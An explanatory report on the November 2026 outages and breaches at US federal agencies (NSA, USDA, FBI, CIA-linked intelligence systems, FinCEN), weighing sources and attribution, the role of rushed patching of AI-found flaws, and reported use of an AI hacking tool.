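# The November 2026 cyber incidents at US federal agencies: the CIA, FBI, NSA, Agriculture Department and Treasury

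## The agencies, the systems and the order of events

In November 2026 a run of computer failures and break-ins at US federal agencies became public within about ten days. The National Security Agency's internal network for classified messages stopped working. Press reports, and in one case the agency itself, then disclosed that hackers had got into systems at the Department of Agriculture, a crime database that the Federal Bureau of Investigation runs for police across the country, an unclassified intelligence system that the Central Intelligence Agency uses, and part of the Treasury bureau that tracks suspicious money. On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials now believed hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the break-ins. The hackers had used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released that summer, according to the summary by Constantin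 (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. (Many outlets write "Artex".)

The agency incidents came amid other technology failures in the United States. Microsoft 365, an email and office service, failed on Thursday 12 November. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration ordered a nationwide ground stop, a halt to departures, which disrupted nearly 20,000 flights, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Department of Agriculture hit by cyberattack this week* (2026). Several large banks had problems on Monday. Stanton (2026) set out this sequence in *What is ARTEX?*, written for Newsweek, and added that on the same Monday hackers had exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to tune their websites, to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organizations. That attack coincided with several failures that officials attributed to technical causes,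 so people following the news that week could easily have confused them.

### What the agencies do

The CIA recruits human sources abroad and writes intelligence analysis for the president and other senior officials. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and works to protect the government's own. It says it leads the government in cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. NSA employees exchange classified information over NSANet, the internal network that failed.

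The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) makes maps and draws intelligence from satellite and aerial images. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Jay Clayton led in November 2026, coordinates the country's spy agencies. The breach of the intelligence system affected the CIA, the NGA and ODNI. The New York Times's first account, which The Straits Times ran as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), described a system for analyzing open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material that anyone can read or buy, such as social media posts, satellite pictures and commercial data sets.

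The FBI investigates federal crimes and foreign spying inside the United States, and hacking falls under both. It also runs the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the database police officers check for outstanding warrants, missing people and stolen property. In November the bureau was itself a victim, and it was investigating its own breach while helping other agencies investigate theirs.

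The Agriculture Department lends to farmers and pays them under a range of federal programs. It also inspects meat and runs food aid. One of the systems that hackers reached was a tool for farmer payments, according to a source in ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the suspicious activity reports that banks must file when transactions look like money laundering or fraud, and investigators use those reports.

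Two other offices are responsible for preventing such incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks and warns them about software flaws. By the start of the month, job cuts had depleted it and it had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, according to the Reuters report *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), published by AsiaOne. The national cyber director works in the White House and coordinates policy across the government. President Trump dismissed the director, Sean Cairncross, on 19 November. He chose Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as the successor, subject to Senate confirmation, according to an Axios report relayed by Xinhua. Clayton, one of the government's main public voices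 on the incidents, became acting cyber director in the meantime, and so also headed an office that one of the incidents had affected.

### Outages, intrusions and attribution

An outage means a system has stopped working, whatever the cause. An intrusion, or breach, means someone has got into a system without authorization, whether or not they took anything. A system can fail without an intrusion, and an intruder can come and go for weeks while the system keeps working.

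A bank or a farmer trying to log in can't easily tell an intrusion from a crash, because defenders who find an intruder often take systems offline themselves. FinCEN took some of its systems offline "as a proactive measure" after discovering unauthorized access, as Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. Technicians at the Agriculture Department did the same with several of their systems.

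NSANet, by contrast, crashed without any reported intruder. Clayton blamed patching, the installation of updates that fix flaws (vulnerabilities) in software, and said some systems had not come back up afterwards, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Specialist reporters sometimes blurred the distinction between crashes and intrusions too. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) included the NSA's trouble in a list of recent "intrusions" at security agencies, although administration officials had repeatedly denied that a cyberattack caused it. The word "cyberattack" is itself ambiguous, because journalists use it for both break-ins and deliberate disruption.

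Agencies also separate classified systems from unclassified ones. Information is classified when the government has formally judged that its release would damage national security. Agencies keep it on networks, such as NSANet, that are separate from the public internet and open only to people with a security clearance. Unclassified systems hold everything else, and many must accept outside connections so that banks can file reports and farmers can collect payments.

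"Unclassified" is a legal status, and a leak of unclassified records can still do harm. People on a list of outstanding warrants could learn that they are wanted, and a suspicious activity report can name a bank customer whom nobody has charged with anything. The people who described the intelligence breach to The New York Times said that it had not put classified material in jeopardy, though readers might infer from Reuters's phrase "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI" that hackers had reached state secrets.

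Attribution is a judgment about who carried out an intrusion. Investigators need separate evidence to establish which tool the hackers used, who the hackers were, and whether a government sent them.

Traces left on a victim's machines can reveal which tool an intruder used, but identifying ARTEX narrows the list of suspects only a little. The FBI wrote in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used it since at least August. The developer took down the original code on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The use of ARTEX may still be useful evidence alongside other clues. Two people familiar with the intelligence breach told The New York Times in November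 that it was among the early signs pointing to China.

To identify a group, investigators look for links to earlier intrusions or to particular people, such as the servers the hackers rented, the code they reused and the hours they worked. To connect the group to a government, investigators need evidence that officials ordered the work or paid for it. This is especially hard with China because, Western officials say, its intelligence services operate alongside a vast network of private contractors. Beijing routinely denies the accusations. Investigators can still make the connection in some cases. After hackers broke into the Treasury in 2024, US prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals, two of them officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, as Greig recalled. For the November breaches, officials had told The New York Times by 4 December that hackers tied to China were "most likely"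 involved. Below, "China-linked" means that the source cited judges that the hackers have ties to China, while whether the Chinese government directed them remains open.

### The order of events

Most of the dates in the coverage are publication dates. This hardly matters for an outage that grounds flights, because people notice it immediately. But an intrusion can go undetected for months, and the agency may not disclose it until some time after detecting it.

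DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) first reported the Agriculture Department breach in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, which the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW published on Thursday 19 November, based on an internal email. A weaker source, the Daily Mail's *Cybersecurity breach at USDA triggers widespread shutdowns* (2026), dated that email to Monday 16 November and said that systems had been down since at least then. NBC News also placed the attack "earlier this week". Nobody has said publicly when the hackers first got in.

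Those three days matter for interpreting the House Homeland Security Committee hearing on Wednesday 18 November. Clayton, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia testified that they had no evidence that hacking caused the recent outages, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. They were answering questions about Microsoft, the ground stop, the banks and the NSA. The public had not yet heard of any of the four intrusions, so the testimony neither confirms nor contradicts what came out afterwards. But if the Daily Mail's date is right, security staff at the Agriculture Department had found their incident at least two days before the hearing.

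According to Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, sources told CNN, and later the Associated Press, that the attack on the FBI's database took place on Thursday 19 November. CNN published its report the next day. No date is available for the breach of the intelligence system. The New York Times reported on 24 November only that the agencies had "recently discovered" it. Press reports give two dates for FinCEN's case, neither of which is the date of the intrusion. FinCEN posted its notice on the evening of Tuesday 24 November, and several outlets reported it on Wednesday.

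The NSA's outage became public the same day it disrupted the network. CNN reported it first, and a defense official then confirmed to Tucker and Toropin that the affected system was NSANet (*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026).

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI alert on ARTEX | 13 November | 13 November, from the FBI | FBI |
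| Nationwide air traffic ground stop | 13 November, for about four hours | 13 November | Stanton; Matishak |
| NSANet outage | 17 November, with about three days of disruption | 17 November, from CNN, then an NSA statement | Tucker and Toropin; Matishak |
| House Homeland Security Committee hearing | 18 November | 18 November | Matishak |
| Agriculture Department breach | Date of intrusion not public; staff reportedly knew by 16 November | 19 November, from Nextgov/FCW | DiMolfetta and Heckman; Daily Mail |
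| Attack on the FBI's NCIC database | 19 November, according to unnamed sources | 20 November, from CNN | Greig |
| Breach of the intelligence system used by the CIA, NGA and ODNI | Date of intrusion not public | 24 November, from The New York Times | The Straits Times |
| FinCEN breach | Date of intrusion not public | 24 November, from The Verge and a FinCEN notice | Greig |
| Officials' suspicion of China-linked hackers in several of the breaches | Judgment formed between 24 November and 4 December | 4 December, from The New York Times | Constantin |

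The ARTEX alert came before any of the federal breaches became public. The FBI listed government among the sectors that ARTEX users had targeted worldwide, but Stanton noted that as of 17 November officials had not connected the tool to any of that week's disruptions.

### Why so little is on the record

FinCEN has been the most forthcoming agency, posting a public notice and answering some questions through a spokesperson. The NSA issued a three-sentence statement attributing the trouble to "scheduled routine maintenance" without explaining what had gone wrong. The CIA declined to comment to The New York Times and the trade outlet CyberScoop. The NGA did not respond, and neither did the FBI when The Record, another trade outlet, asked about the bureau's database. After the 4 December report, CISA declined to comment to Reuters, and the White House, the FBI and the Chinese Embassy in Washington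 did not immediately respond.

Some of this silence is ordinary, because an agency that describes what it has found also shows the intruder what it has missed. But it means that most of the known facts come from anonymous sources whose motives outsiders cannot examine. The New York Times's sources on the intelligence breach asked for anonymity because they were discussing a sensitive security matter that was not yet public. NBC's report on the Agriculture Department cited two former officials. The Associated Press story about the crime database, which ABC News ran as *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), relied on a single source.

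The reporting rests on fewer sources than the volume of coverage may suggest. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was repeating NBC, while Reuters and Constantin were both summarizing The New York Times. A dozen articles about one breach may go back to two or three people. CyberScoop found its own source for the intelligence breach, which counts as some confirmation unless that person had also spoken to The New York Times. Readers cannot tell whether that happened.

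Statements from named officials can also be wrong, though the officials can at least be held to what they said. Mullin said on television that AI might have been responsible for the ground stop, and he and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave varying explanations of it before the hearing.

For these reasons, the sections below distinguish three kinds of speaker. They give the name and office of officials who spoke openly. They use "unnamed official" for someone whom a news outlet identified only as working for the government, and "unnamed source" for people "familiar with the matter" who may or may not work for the government, and they give the number of such people where the outlet did. They name outside firms and note whether each examined evidence or commented without doing so. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, studied material from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented,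 whereas the security firm Huntress emailed CyberScoop a comment on what such a breach could reveal. The sections do not strengthen or weaken speakers' hedges, such as "most likely" and "appears".

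## The failure of the NSA's classified network

NSANet, the NSA's intranet for secret and top-secret messages, went down on Tuesday 17 November. Bertrand, Lillis and colleagues (2026) broke the news for CNN in *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say*, citing six people familiar with the matter. The NSA acknowledged a problem that afternoon. By Friday the network was close to normal.

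### Three days of disruption

Accounts differ on how badly NSANet failed. According to Al-Monitor's *NSA’s secret communications system suffers hourslong outage* (2026), a person familiar with the outage said that NSANet failed early on Tuesday morning, stayed down all afternoon, and had already cut out several times in the previous month. A source in Matishak's *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (2026) said that service was intermittent and that the system had not completely shut down. Both accounts could be true if some employees could reach the network and others couldn't. The sources agree that the trouble began before Tuesday, and another person told Matishak that NSANet had been unstable for weeks, frustrating its users.

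The NSA eased the strain on the network partly by keeping staff away. Tens of thousands of employees sign in each morning, and logging in taxed the system more than any other activity, so managers staggered arrivals at the headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported on Wednesday that the agency had closed the campus to most employees by Tuesday evening. A late-night "Code Gray" notice told non-essential staff to arrive at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, which the NSA later changed to the afternoon. The cafeteria and the campus Starbucks stayed shut. By then the network was working again, according to one source, who guessed that full restoration would take another day or two.

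On Friday morning, the NSA told its workforce in a recorded message that it was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions". Some facilities were still opening late, and some employees had to check in with their supervisors first. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the recovery the same day in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. The disruption had also reached NSA Georgia, which focuses its intelligence work on the Middle East.

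Two sources told Matishak that the failure had not hurt intelligence operations in Georgia or curtailed the agency's support for President Trump's trip to Asia, where he met the leaders of China and Russia. The NSA also has backup centers around the country, which were expected to take on some of the work of collecting foreign communications. These assurances are plausible, but they come from the agency and people close to it, and the NSA would have good reason to keep foreign governments from learning of a gap in its coverage. At the least, the headquarters lost a good deal of working time.

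### What the NSA conceded and left out

In a statement on Tuesday afternoon, the NSA acknowledged that a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance had affected "some internal systems". The agency said that its most important capabilities remained fully operational and that its infrastructure had several layers of redundancy, meaning spare systems that take over when others fail.

The agency did not name NSANet or say how long the trouble had lasted or what the technicians had been maintaining. Its description of the disruption as "temporary" was fair on Tuesday afternoon, but the disruption continued for two more days. The mention of scheduled maintenance could also mislead readers into thinking that the NSA had planned the outage. Al-Monitor's source had seen no evidence of that. The two accounts are compatible, since technicians can schedule an update without expecting it to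 take down the network.

The NSA neither confirmed nor denied a cyberattack, and the early denials came from unnamed people. Two US officials said there was no evidence of an attack as of noon on Tuesday, according to CBS News' *NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say*. Two people familiar with the situation told Matishak much the same, and Al-Monitor's source saw no evidence to suspect an attack "at this time". DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported no immediate signs of an attack and said the outage might be linked to a series of software upgrades on the network.

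These denials are weak evidence on their own. Investigators can't rule out a careful intruder within a few hours, and most of the sources hedged accordingly. The lead about upgrades is more useful because it suggests a cause that others could check.

In television interviews that day, Clayton traced the outage to maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. PHP can also run an intranet, which delivers pages to employees much as a public site does to visitors. On Wednesday Matishak's source said Clayton's account was correct. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that multiple sources also attributed the outage to the patching of PHP vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) noted that the NSA itself had not identified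 PHP as the cause.

Some of these sources may have been repeating Clayton. Matishak's source knew the staff schedules and the state of the network, which suggests inside knowledge, but may not have seen the technicians' diagnosis. The PHP explanation is still probably right, because DiMolfetta's sources were already pointing to upgrades on the day of the outage, and a series of upgrades explains weeks of instability better than one night's maintenance does. The NSA has published nothing that would let an outsider check this explanation.

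### The other outages of those days

The NSA's failure attracted more suspicion than it might have in a quieter week. Kuo (2026) wrote in *Patch Me If You Can*, a personal newsletter post, that Microsoft's failure had affected Outlook users in more than 70 countries and that the ground stop was the longest nationwide halt to departures since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kuo also noted that customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist had reported problems on the same day as customers of JPMorgan Chase.

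| Date | Organization | Effect | Stated cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Global failure of Outlook and other products, for about 24 hours | A "latent defect" related to insufficient server capacity; a Microsoft official spoke of a months-old bug | Al-Monitor; Matishak |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Nationwide ground stop, for about four hours | A faulty upgrade to air traffic control communications, according to Mullin | Al-Monitor; Matishak |
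| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Disrupted service, with ripple effects in the financial system | A "technical issue", without further detail | Tucker and Toropin |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delayed departures, for 60 to 90 minutes | A "widespread system outage", without further detail | Al-Monitor; Kuo |
| 17 November | Apple | Failure of the App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update | Tucker and Toropin |
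| 17 November | NSA | Three days of disruption to NSANet | Scheduled maintenance, according to the NSA; PHP patching, according to Clayton | NSA; Matishak |

Three of the six stated causes involve a change just made to a working system. Microsoft instead blamed a bug that had been in the software for months and needed no new patch to trigger it. JPMorgan Chase and United described their problems without explaining them.

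The cause of the ground stop is less settled than the table suggests. Mullin blamed a software upgrade, but Tucker and Toropin described a system overload. An Associated Press headline on the page that carried Tucker and Toropin's article reported a nationwide pause in installations of routers, which direct traffic between networks, after the ground stop. These accounts could describe one chain of events, in which new equipment or software overloaded an old communications system. The ground stop would then be the result of a failed modernization project rather than a failed security patch.

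### How a patch can cause an outage

The explanation that gained ground that week was that a surge in software patches had probably caused the recent tech outages. AI tools help people find software flaws faster and more cheaply, so software makers have to issue more emergency fixes, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure.

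Administrators then have to install the fixes, and they have little time. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out where the flaw was and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Cautious administrators normally test a patch on a spare copy of the system and then on a few machines before installing it on the rest, which takes days or weeks. When hundreds of patches arrive together, they must either leave known flaws unpatched or cut back on testing.

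An untested patch can break a system in several ways. It may remove a behavior that an older program relies on, so that the program stops working. It may require a restart, and a server that has run for years may not start again cleanly. Even when the servers come back, thousands of users may try to log in at once and overload them. The NSA seems to have had at least the last two problems. Clayton said that some systems had not come back up as expected, and managers were still rationing logins on the second day.

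Old equipment raises the odds of failure. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expected businesses to struggle to upgrade aging systems not designed for modern threats. Government networks often have the same difficulty. According to Matishak, Clayton told the House committee that networks that mix equipment from several decades are hard to upgrade. The experts in The Straits Times said one reason rushed patches fail is that they change core systems.

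All of this could happen without an attacker. Forlini (2026) wrote in *'A failure of implementation'*, for Fortune, that technicians were scrambling to fix flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the fixes were causing failures.

### How much of a consensus there was

Starks (2026) collected the views of this explanation's supporters in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, published by CyberScoop on 18 November. Their positions differed more than the headline suggests.

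Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, came closest to describing the full chain of causes. He said AI was exposing flaws across enormous numbers of systems, and the pressure to patch them all at once was straining systems that were not built for it. He said this "appears" to be what was happening and that the evidence "so far" pointed to legitimate security work, but that investigators still had to establish what had happened. Warner may have seen classified briefings, but he was talking about the outages in general and did not cite any particular patch or system.

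Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, Warner's counterpart on the House Intelligence Committee, made the weaker claim that it was "possible" faster patching could cause more frequent outages. He defended the fast pace as vital to security. His comments do not establish what had brought down any particular system that week.

Representative James Walkinshaw, another Virginia Democrat, gave the bluntest response to Clayton's testimony that the outages were unrelated. He said they were no coincidence, because attacks were "exploding" and everyone was "frantically patching systems". Their accounts may be compatible. If a wave of patches strains every large organization, several may break their own systems in the same week. Each failure would then have its own technical cause, as Clayton said, even though the rush to patch contributed to all of them, as Walkinshaw said.

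The administration's witnesses accepted the part of the argument about patching, but reporters differed on whether they accepted the part about AI. Starks wrote that they had not specified that flaws found by AI were the reason for the patches. Matishak, covering the same hearing, wrote that they had blamed emerging AI capabilities along with aging infrastructure and heavier patching. Clayton attributed the rising rate of patching to advances "in compute, and in applications", a phrase that could well refer to AI but does not mention it.

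The only reported evidence connecting the banks to AI-driven patching came from the Washington Sun, which reported that industry and government officials had told Congress in briefings that patches for AI-discovered flaws were to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, and Starks all repeated this report, so their articles do not independently confirm it. But the claim is more specific than anything in the lawmakers' statements. Tangermann identified the people who had briefed Congress as Wall Street and NSA sources, who would have been able to know what their own technicians had done. A congressional official told the Washington Sun that organizations were pushing through more patches at once than "the system was designed for".

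The patching explanation fits the NSA outage best, since a named official and several unnamed sources all identified the patched software. It may well fit the bank outages too, if the Washington Sun's account of the briefings is accurate. Apple blamed an internal update, which may or may not have been a security fix. The ground stop looks more like a failed upgrade, United gave no cause, and Microsoft's account suggests a cause other than patching.

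AI's role in the NSA outage is harder to establish. Matishak wrote on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the PHP flaw. A careful version of the "consensus" would be that hurried changes to old systems probably caused some of that week's outages, and that AI probably made the hurry worse.

### AI as a cause of patches and as a tool for attackers

Much of the coverage confused two very different claims about AI. In the patching account, AI helps to find a flaw, a software maker fixes it, and a technician breaks something while installing the fix, so AI is an indirect cause of an accident. In the other, an attacker uses AI to break into a system, as hackers have done with ARTEX.

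Someone who read only the headlines could have concluded that an AI system had taken down the NSA's network. According to Tangermann's full headline, AI "caused the massive outages", but the article was about updates meant to keep attackers out. On 17 November, the day before Forlini's piece appeared, Fortune ran a story with a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets being "under attack from rogue AI".

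The two roles affect each other. Administrators hurry to install patches partly because they expect attackers to use AI to find the same flaws, and Clayton told the committee that malicious actors were already using new capabilities to scan for them. Attackers could also exploit the period between a patch's release and its installation. Starks reported that the witnesses at the hearing had seen no sign of this, though their testimony concerned only the outages.

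A faulty patch and an intrusion would leave different evidence. If a patch caused the failure, the administrators' records should show who installed it and when, and removing or correcting it should restore the system. An intrusion may leave unfamiliar logins, malicious programs or traffic to outside servers. Evidence of one would not rule out the other, because a bad patch could break a network that also had an intruder on it. The public has seen neither kind of record from NSANet.

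### Why CyberScoop listed the NSA among the intrusions

On 24 November, Starks published a list of "intrusions" that included the NSA. Taken literally, that list would contradict everything officials had said about NSANet.

The supporting link for the NSA leads to an article from a week before, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026). It covers a speech in which Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, argued that organizations should prepare for disruption whether it comes from an attack, a bad patch or "a modernization update gone awry". The article mentions the NSA once and contains no report of an intruder there. A reporter asked Andersen about the failure of the NSA's internal communications system, and he referred the question to the Defense Department. He also said that CISA had found no indication of malicious activity behind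 the air traffic ground stop.

The later coverage doesn't support a break-in at the NSA either. On 18 November, Starks reported that officials thought cyberattacks were almost certainly not responsible for the outages. Between then and 24 November, Matishak and DiMolfetta both reported that the network was recovering, and both connected its failure to PHP patching. In the 24 November article, which was about a different breach, Starks cited no new source on the NSA and gave the subject half a sentence. He would very likely have written more if he had learned of a break-in there.

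"Intrusions" was therefore most likely a slip, made while summarizing two weeks of bad news in one line. An undisclosed intrusion remains possible, since the NSA has neither published its findings nor addressed the question in its statement. But the available evidence suggests that the agency's own maintenance caused the outage, so the NSA does not belong on a list of agencies that hackers breached that month.

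## The breaches at the Agriculture Department and the Treasury's FinCEN

Richard Fordyce, the Agriculture Department's under secretary for farm production and conservation, told reporters in Kansas City on Friday 20 November that his department's computer trouble was a "cyberthreat" and not a "software update", according to ABC News. The trouble had begun with a break-in, whereas officials had attributed a series of other failures that week to maintenance. Four days later the Treasury's FinCEN disclosed that someone had got into its systems too. Both agencies took systems offline themselves, so much of the disruption that farmers and banks noticed came from the response to the intrusions rather than from the hackers' actions.

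### The password reset at the Agriculture Department

The Agriculture Department's Cybersecurity and Privacy Operations Center found the problem. Congress funded the center in 2009 to handle security incidents across all the department's agencies, and its staff continually monitor the department's computers, according to the department.

On Monday 16 November, Chris Rottler, acting assistant chief information officer of the Agriculture Department's Farm Production and Conservation Business Center, told staff by email that the center had "uncovered a security incident". The center supports the agencies that lend to farmers, pay them for conservation work and run crop insurance. DiMolfetta and Heckman read the email and spoke to three people familiar with the matter. J News Network's *USDA takes farmer payment systems offline after a “security incident”* (2026) relayed their account in detail.

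They dated the email to Monday, as the Daily Mail did. A source separately told ABC News that the farm production staff had sent out a notice that day about a security breach. The department therefore knew of its incident before Wednesday's House hearing, but it is unknown whether anyone had told the witnesses.

Rottler wrote that the outages were happening because technicians had to "reset all database passwords in all environments" and then reset every application. An application such as the department's loan software usually keeps its records in a separate database and logs in with a stored password. An intruder who reaches the application's server may be able to read that password, open the database directly and copy or change the records. If other databases use the same password, the intruder can open them too.

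Changing the passwords locks out the intruder, but also every application that still uses the old ones. Technicians have to give each application its new password and restart it, and any they miss will fail. "All environments" normally includes the copies of a system that programmers use to build and test software, as well as the copy that serves the public. The reset took days, which is unsurprising at that scale.

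Security staff often change every password when they can't tell which ones an intruder has seen, so the reset doesn't show that the hackers had stolen them all. The long list of failed applications therefore mostly reflects the department's caution, and the hackers may have entered far fewer systems.

### Which systems the hackers entered

The best evidence concerns the system that pays farmers. Two former department officials told NBC News that the department had informed employees on Thursday 19 November that hackers had got into the system (Henderson, 2026, *USDA Cyberattack Hits System That Pays Farmers, Officials Say*). The officials presumably heard this from people who still worked there. But a source also told ABC News that the attack had affected the payment tool, and Fordyce's remarks the next day fit both accounts.

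The source who told ABC News about the Monday notice described a breach "involving" all the mapping, payment and contracting systems, and said the department had shut them down until further notice. This could mean that hackers had entered all three kinds of system, or that they had entered only one and the department closed the others because they shared databases or passwords with it.

| System | What people use it for | What happened | Evidence that hackers entered it | Source |
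|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer payment system | Paying farmers under federal programs | Went offline | Two former officials, citing what the department told employees | Henderson; Xinhua |
| Mapping and contracting systems | Maps of farmland; contracts | Department shut them down | Unclear; one source spoke of a breach "involving" them | ABC News |
| Farm Service Agency loan software | Making and managing farm loans | Employees reported outages | None | Henderson |
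| ProTracts | Releasing payments for conservation work | Employees reported outages | None | Henderson |
| Crop insurance and harvest-loss systems | Covering farmers for bad weather and poor yields | Disrupted | None | Henderson |
| Status tools for loans and other aid | Checking notifications and applications | Staff could not open them | None | J News Network |
| Virtual private network | Connecting staff to the internal network from elsewhere | Some staff had trouble on Thursday | None | J News Network |

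The problem with the virtual private network is the hardest item to interpret. J News Network reported it, citing one of the three people familiar with the matter and a separate notice, but gave no cause. Because such networks let people connect from outside, hackers often use them to get in, and defenders often restrict them after a breach. The problem could also be an ordinary fault.

NBC News called the incident the first of the recent outages known to have been caused by an outsider breaking in. That is accurate in the sense that the break-in started the chain of events, but according to Rottler's email the immediate cause was the password reset, and nobody has reported that the hackers disabled anything. Hackers who wanted money or disruption would more likely have locked or wiped the systems. The lack of reported damage fits spying or data theft better, although the department may have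 caught the hackers before they could do either.

The former officials also warned that hackers could use the payment system to reach more sensitive records, including food safety data and research on diseases that spread from animals to people. The warning is reasonable because an intruder inside one system can look for passwords and network connections that lead to others, but no report has shown that the hackers reached those records.

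In November, nobody publicly named a culprit or explained how the hackers got in. Officials later suspected that China-linked hackers had used ARTEX at the department.

### What the department said about the data

DiMolfetta and Heckman reported on Thursday that it was unclear whether the hackers had copied any data. The next day Fordyce said that "there was no Personally Identifiable Information" exposed, meaning names, Social Security numbers, bank details or anything else that could identify a particular person. The department also said it had lost no data, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Confirms Cyberthreat on Loan Software Amid Widespread Systems Outages* (2026).

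Fordyce was the most senior named official to discuss the breach, and he did not hedge as the anonymous sources had. But he gave his assurance only four days after Rottler's email, while technicians were restarting applications. Investigators normally check database logs and outbound network traffic to establish that nobody has copied any records, but the logs may be incomplete or the intruder may have altered them. Henderson noted that nobody had independently verified Fordyce's statement.

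His assurance is also hard to reconcile with the former officials' account. A system that pays farmers must store their identities and payment details. If hackers got into that system and saw no personal information, either the department stopped them before they reached the records or they entered a part that held none. The department has not said which happened.

The wording may also exclude some stolen data. "Lost" can mean deleted, which wouldn't cover files that a thief copied while leaving the originals in place. A promise about personal information wouldn't necessarily cover maps or contracts.

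The answer matters to farmers. Scott Marlow, a former senior official at the department, told NPR in 2025 that loan files lay out a borrower's finances in full, down to any payments missed. The Farm Service Agency often lends to small farmers who can't get bank credit, so many borrowers had little choice about handing over their records. Henderson pointed out that these borrowers include Black farmers, who spent decades fighting the department over discrimination in the same loan programs. The loan software was among the systems that went down, though nobody has said that hackers entered it.

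### What farmers could not do

For most of the week, staff could not reliably look up the status of a loan or an aid application, and neither could farmers using the online tools. The disruption reached the local offices of the Farm Service Agency and the Natural Resources Conservation Service, where many farmers deal with the department in person.

Accounts differ on whether any money arrived late. Henderson wrote on Friday that nobody had confirmed a delayed payment, and Inland News Today's *USDA cyber breach adds to growing US tech turmoil* (2026) reported that officials had not disclosed whether there were delays or how many farmers the disruption affected. But DTN Progressive Farmer reported that the disruption had delayed some loans, payments and conservation work. Its account is probably more reliable, because DTN specializes in agriculture and had spoken to both Fordyce and Farm Service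 Agency head Bill Beam. It doesn't establish how many farmers waited or for how long.

Ryan Marquardt, vice president of the Iowa Farmers Union, told ABC News that the late-November disruption had come just as farmers were bringing crops and animals to market, repaying loans and finishing their annual accounts. A farmer who sells a crop that secures a federal loan may need the lender's records to settle the debt, so a stalled loan system can delay repayments as well as new loans. Marquardt said on Friday that the disruption appeared to be in its fifth day, and he asked the department to say "when farmers can make and receive payments again".

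Two enrollment deadlines were also close:

- Farmers had until 11 December to enroll in Agriculture Risk Coverage or Price Loss Coverage, which pay out when crop revenue or prices fall below set levels.
- Dairy farmers had until 18 December to sign up for the 2027 Dairy Margin Coverage program, which pays when the gap between milk prices and feed costs gets too narrow.

Henderson reported on 20 November that the department had not announced an extension for either. If the systems came back when Fordyce expected, crop farmers would still have about three weeks, including Thanksgiving, which was probably enough for most of them. The main risk was to people who had planned to enroll that week or whose local office now had a backlog.

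No date is available for the full recovery of service. The department warned staff in a technical bulletin on Thursday that applications "may continue to experience intermittent outages throughout the week". Fordyce said on Friday that most systems should be back by the end of the day and that work on the rest would continue over the weekend.

The breach became public on the same day as an audit of how the government protects the food supply from hackers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether the Agriculture Department and the Food and Drug Administration met 16 cybersecurity requirements. Inland News Today reported that the agencies had not fully met five of them. (Henderson's wording could suggest that they fell short on all 16, but the more specific figure is probably right.) The gaps included sharing threat information with CISA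 and preparing for emergencies. Neither agency had rehearsed its response to a cyberattack on the food sector since 2024, and both cited a lack of staff and resources. The Agriculture Department disputed the recommendations and told the auditors it had no plans for more exercises.

The requirements in the audit concern the government's work to protect farms and food companies, so they are weak evidence about how well the department guarded its own payment system before the breach.

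### FinCEN's notice

FinCEN disclosed its breach on the evening of Tuesday 24 November, in a banner at the top of the website where banks file their reports. The bureau said it was investigating an incident that had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems", Greig reported. It had taken some systems offline as a precaution. The filing website was still running, but the bureau warned that some services might be temporarily unavailable.

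FinCEN did not name the systems the intruder entered or the ones FinCEN itself shut down, so outsiders can't tell the two groups apart even as roughly as they can at the Agriculture Department. A "limited subset" could be one unimportant server or a few very important ones.

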